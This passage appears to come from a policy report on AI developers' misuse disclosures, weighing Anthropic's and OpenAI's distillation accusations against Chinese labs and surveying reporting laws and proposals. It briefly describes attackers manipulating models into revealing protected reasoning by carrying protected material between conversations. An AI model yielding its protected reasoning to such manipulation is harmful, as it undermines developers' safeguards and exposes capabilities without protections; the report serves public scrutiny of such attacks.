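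Even if all 29 million fell in May and early June, that leaves 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day. This is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Alibaba would have had to keep up that average for weeks after the accusation became public. Anthropic may instead have linked more accounts to Alibaba after sending the letter. Its September report does not explain the difference.

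Outsiders could test some of the September claims. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period. A Moonshot customer who kept copies of their requests could ask Anthropic whether it had received them. Other claims depend on inference. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company to harvest conversations, partly because the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A business that just wanted to profit from selling blocked American models might also offer only those models.

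OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the company first noticed a little suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. These users had manipulated the model into revealing its protected reasoning.

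OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, and did not know whether all of it was connected. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, left out this qualification and summarized the claim as wide-scale distillation by Moonshot. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". That is a poor excuse for giving no evidence at all, since Anthropic had at least described the kinds of evidence it used.

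OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings partly support each other. Both companies described people extracting hidden reasoning by carrying protected material from one conversation into another, and both connected the method to Moonshot. They presumably relied on separate records, but OpenAI published 20 days after Anthropic, so its investigators may already have suspected Moonshot. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, which makes it more credible that the method worked but doesn't help identify who used it.

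A similar overlap occurred in February, when OpenAI warned American lawmakers about DeepSeek. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Just Security treats this as corroboration of Anthropic's claims. It does corroborate them in that a second company found the same pattern in its own records, but both companies had the same interest in making the accusation.

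### What the accused and the critics reply

Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation in September.

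China's commerce ministry has defended the companies. Its first statement came after American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, a model released on 16 July. CSET's introduction to a translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry called the American agencies' accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures.

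The ministry is right that distillation is common. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that the American agencies also consider the technique legitimate. The agencies objected to account misuse and the evasion of companies' controls, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address. But Moonshot and Alibaba would find it hard to make a more specific denial without seeing the account records, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not released.

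Some critics see hypocrisy in Anthropic's February accusations. Fortune (2026) pointed out that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. This weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but has no bearing on whether its competitors used fake accounts.

Anthropic argues that distillation matters to the public as well. It found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities without the original model's safeguards. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, adds that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up just as AI may begin to speed up its own development. These arguments are serious, but they also support measures that would protect Anthropic's business.

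The companies' accusations in February may already have affected policy. On 23 April, the White House concluded in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns of this kind. Officials may have had their own evidence, but they were repeating a complaint the companies had brought to them.

### Are adversaries easier to name than customers?

Most of the state-linked actors in these reports come from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Those countries run many operations, and security firms have tracked their hackers for years. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their services there, so even an innocent user has to hide their location, which may attract attention. These reasons could explain the pattern without any political choice by the companies. But accusing a Chinese hacker is also safer for an American company than accusing an American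 one, who could sue for defamation or complain to a member of Congress.

AI developers have also reported misuse linked to allied and friendly countries. In May 2024, OpenAI named STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm, as the operator of an influence campaign. Anthropic named LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, and described an operator who worked for officials of the United Arab Emirates. Google's February 2026 tracker listed Saudi Arabia with China, Iran and Russia as a source of propaganda made with Gemini. Anthropic also exposed the MEK, which opposes the Iranian government, so its reporting has covered both sides of that conflict.

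American organisations are much harder to find among the named operators. Social media platforms have been more willing to name them. In 2020 Facebook banned Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that had run fake accounts for a conservative group, and in 2022 Meta linked a propaganda network to people associated with the US military. After more than two years of reports on AI misuse, it seems likely that investigators have found at least one case involving an American group that they thought worth publishing.

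Many of the people in the reports paid for their access. Politology, for example, had ordinary subscriptions. But none of the named operators seems to have been an important corporate customer, and a company would lose the most by publishing a case about one. There may have been no such cases, or the companies may have found some and settled them privately.

The companies also write the rules that define misuse. If an American agency used a model for surveillance under a contract that allowed it, the developer would have no violation to report. A Chinese police office that used a VPN to do similar work would break the rules just by logging in.

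The American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed 30 American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American companies published detailed information about new risks involving their products, services or customers, while none of the Chinese companies did. So if American operatives misuse Qwen or Kimi, the public is unlikely to hear about it from Alibaba or Moonshot.

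### What the law requires

In late 2026, neither American nor EU law required an AI developer to publish a threat report. Some laws require developers to tell a government about serious incidents, but misuse by a customer rarely meets the legal definition of such an incident.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Customer misuse generally counts only if it causes a catastrophe, which the law defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things listed in the law, such as giving expert-level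 help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The best-known published cases would not qualify under SB 53. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people approved the main steps, and there is no sign of damage on the scale the law requires. The Yemeni group was building conventional missiles, and its rocket test apparently failed. Anthropic blocked the request about the chikungunya virus. SB 53 also covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if the theft leads to death or injury, but distillation would not count because it copies what a model does without taking its weights.

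New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now gives developers 72 hours to report similar incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, although an executive order can't repeal them.

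The EU AI Act is broader. Since August 2025, it has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A serious incident leads "directly or indirectly" to harms such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

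The word "indirectly" could cover misuse by customers. According to Martin, the hacktivist GTG-50029 attacked several European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Stealing Europeans' personal data might well count as a breach of their fundamental rights. But the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and a company could argue that a model that did what a criminal asked had not malfunctioned. A propaganda campaign that almost nobody saw would probably not count as a serious incident.

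Sharing is voluntary under the main American law on cyber threat data, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government, as long as they remove irrelevant personal information. It suits hacking cases much better than propaganda or biological research. The law lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the next month and later extended it to 30 September 2026.

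| Law | Does misuse by customers count? | Who receives the report? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it causes a catastrophe | Office of Emergency Services | No, but the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office will publish annual reports |
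| EU AI Act and code of practice | Possibly, if it leads to serious harm | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Not routinely |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | No duty to report | Other companies or the government, if a company chooses to share | No, the data is exempt from public-records requests |

Companies' voluntary promises to governments don't fill the gap in misuse reporting. The Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than one of its standard safety levels. That promise concerned the model's capabilities and didn't cover misuse by customers.

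### Proposals for compulsory reporting

The mildest proposal is to keep reporting voluntary but make it more uniform. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to first decide who will use the information and for what decisions, and to make their disclosures more consistent and comparable. This would be a small burden on companies and help readers compare cases, but companies would still choose which cases to publish.

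A stronger proposal is a federal database of AI incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a critic named Thierer warns that such reporting could lead to lawsuits, which would make the proposal hard to pass. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, replies that a well-designed system would reduce this risk, because a company could use its reports to prove it had acted responsibly. That is probably true if the company fixed the problems it reported, but reporting the same problem for two years without fixing it would give the company's opponents evidence against it.

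Some people want AI companies to tell the police when a user appears to be planning violence. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* objects that police would have to sort real threats from false alarms, and that people might stop discussing difficult emotions with a chatbot if they thought it could lead to a police report. It discusses a compromise in which companies would report to an independent body with trained staff, much as Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency.

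Banking also shows that a legal duty to report can lead companies to report too much. American banks and other financial businesses file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly because they can be penalized for reporting too little but rarely for reporting too much. AI developers under a similar duty might send the government every conversation their classifiers flagged. Investigators would have more reports than they could read, and many innocent people's conversations would end up in government files.

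A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for misuse. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. One reason is that a company searching on the government's orders might be acting as its agent, and courts could then rule that the Constitution required a warrant. If a law on AI misuse worked the same way, a developer with few investigators would have little to report, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which look hard for misuse, would appear to have the worst problem.

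Aviation has a system that avoids some of these difficulties. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration does, and it usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. AI developers might accept a similar arrangement more readily than a public database, and it could cover attacks that they stopped in time. But anonymised reports would leave out the names of companies and attackers, so the public would learn less about each case than from a good voluntary report.
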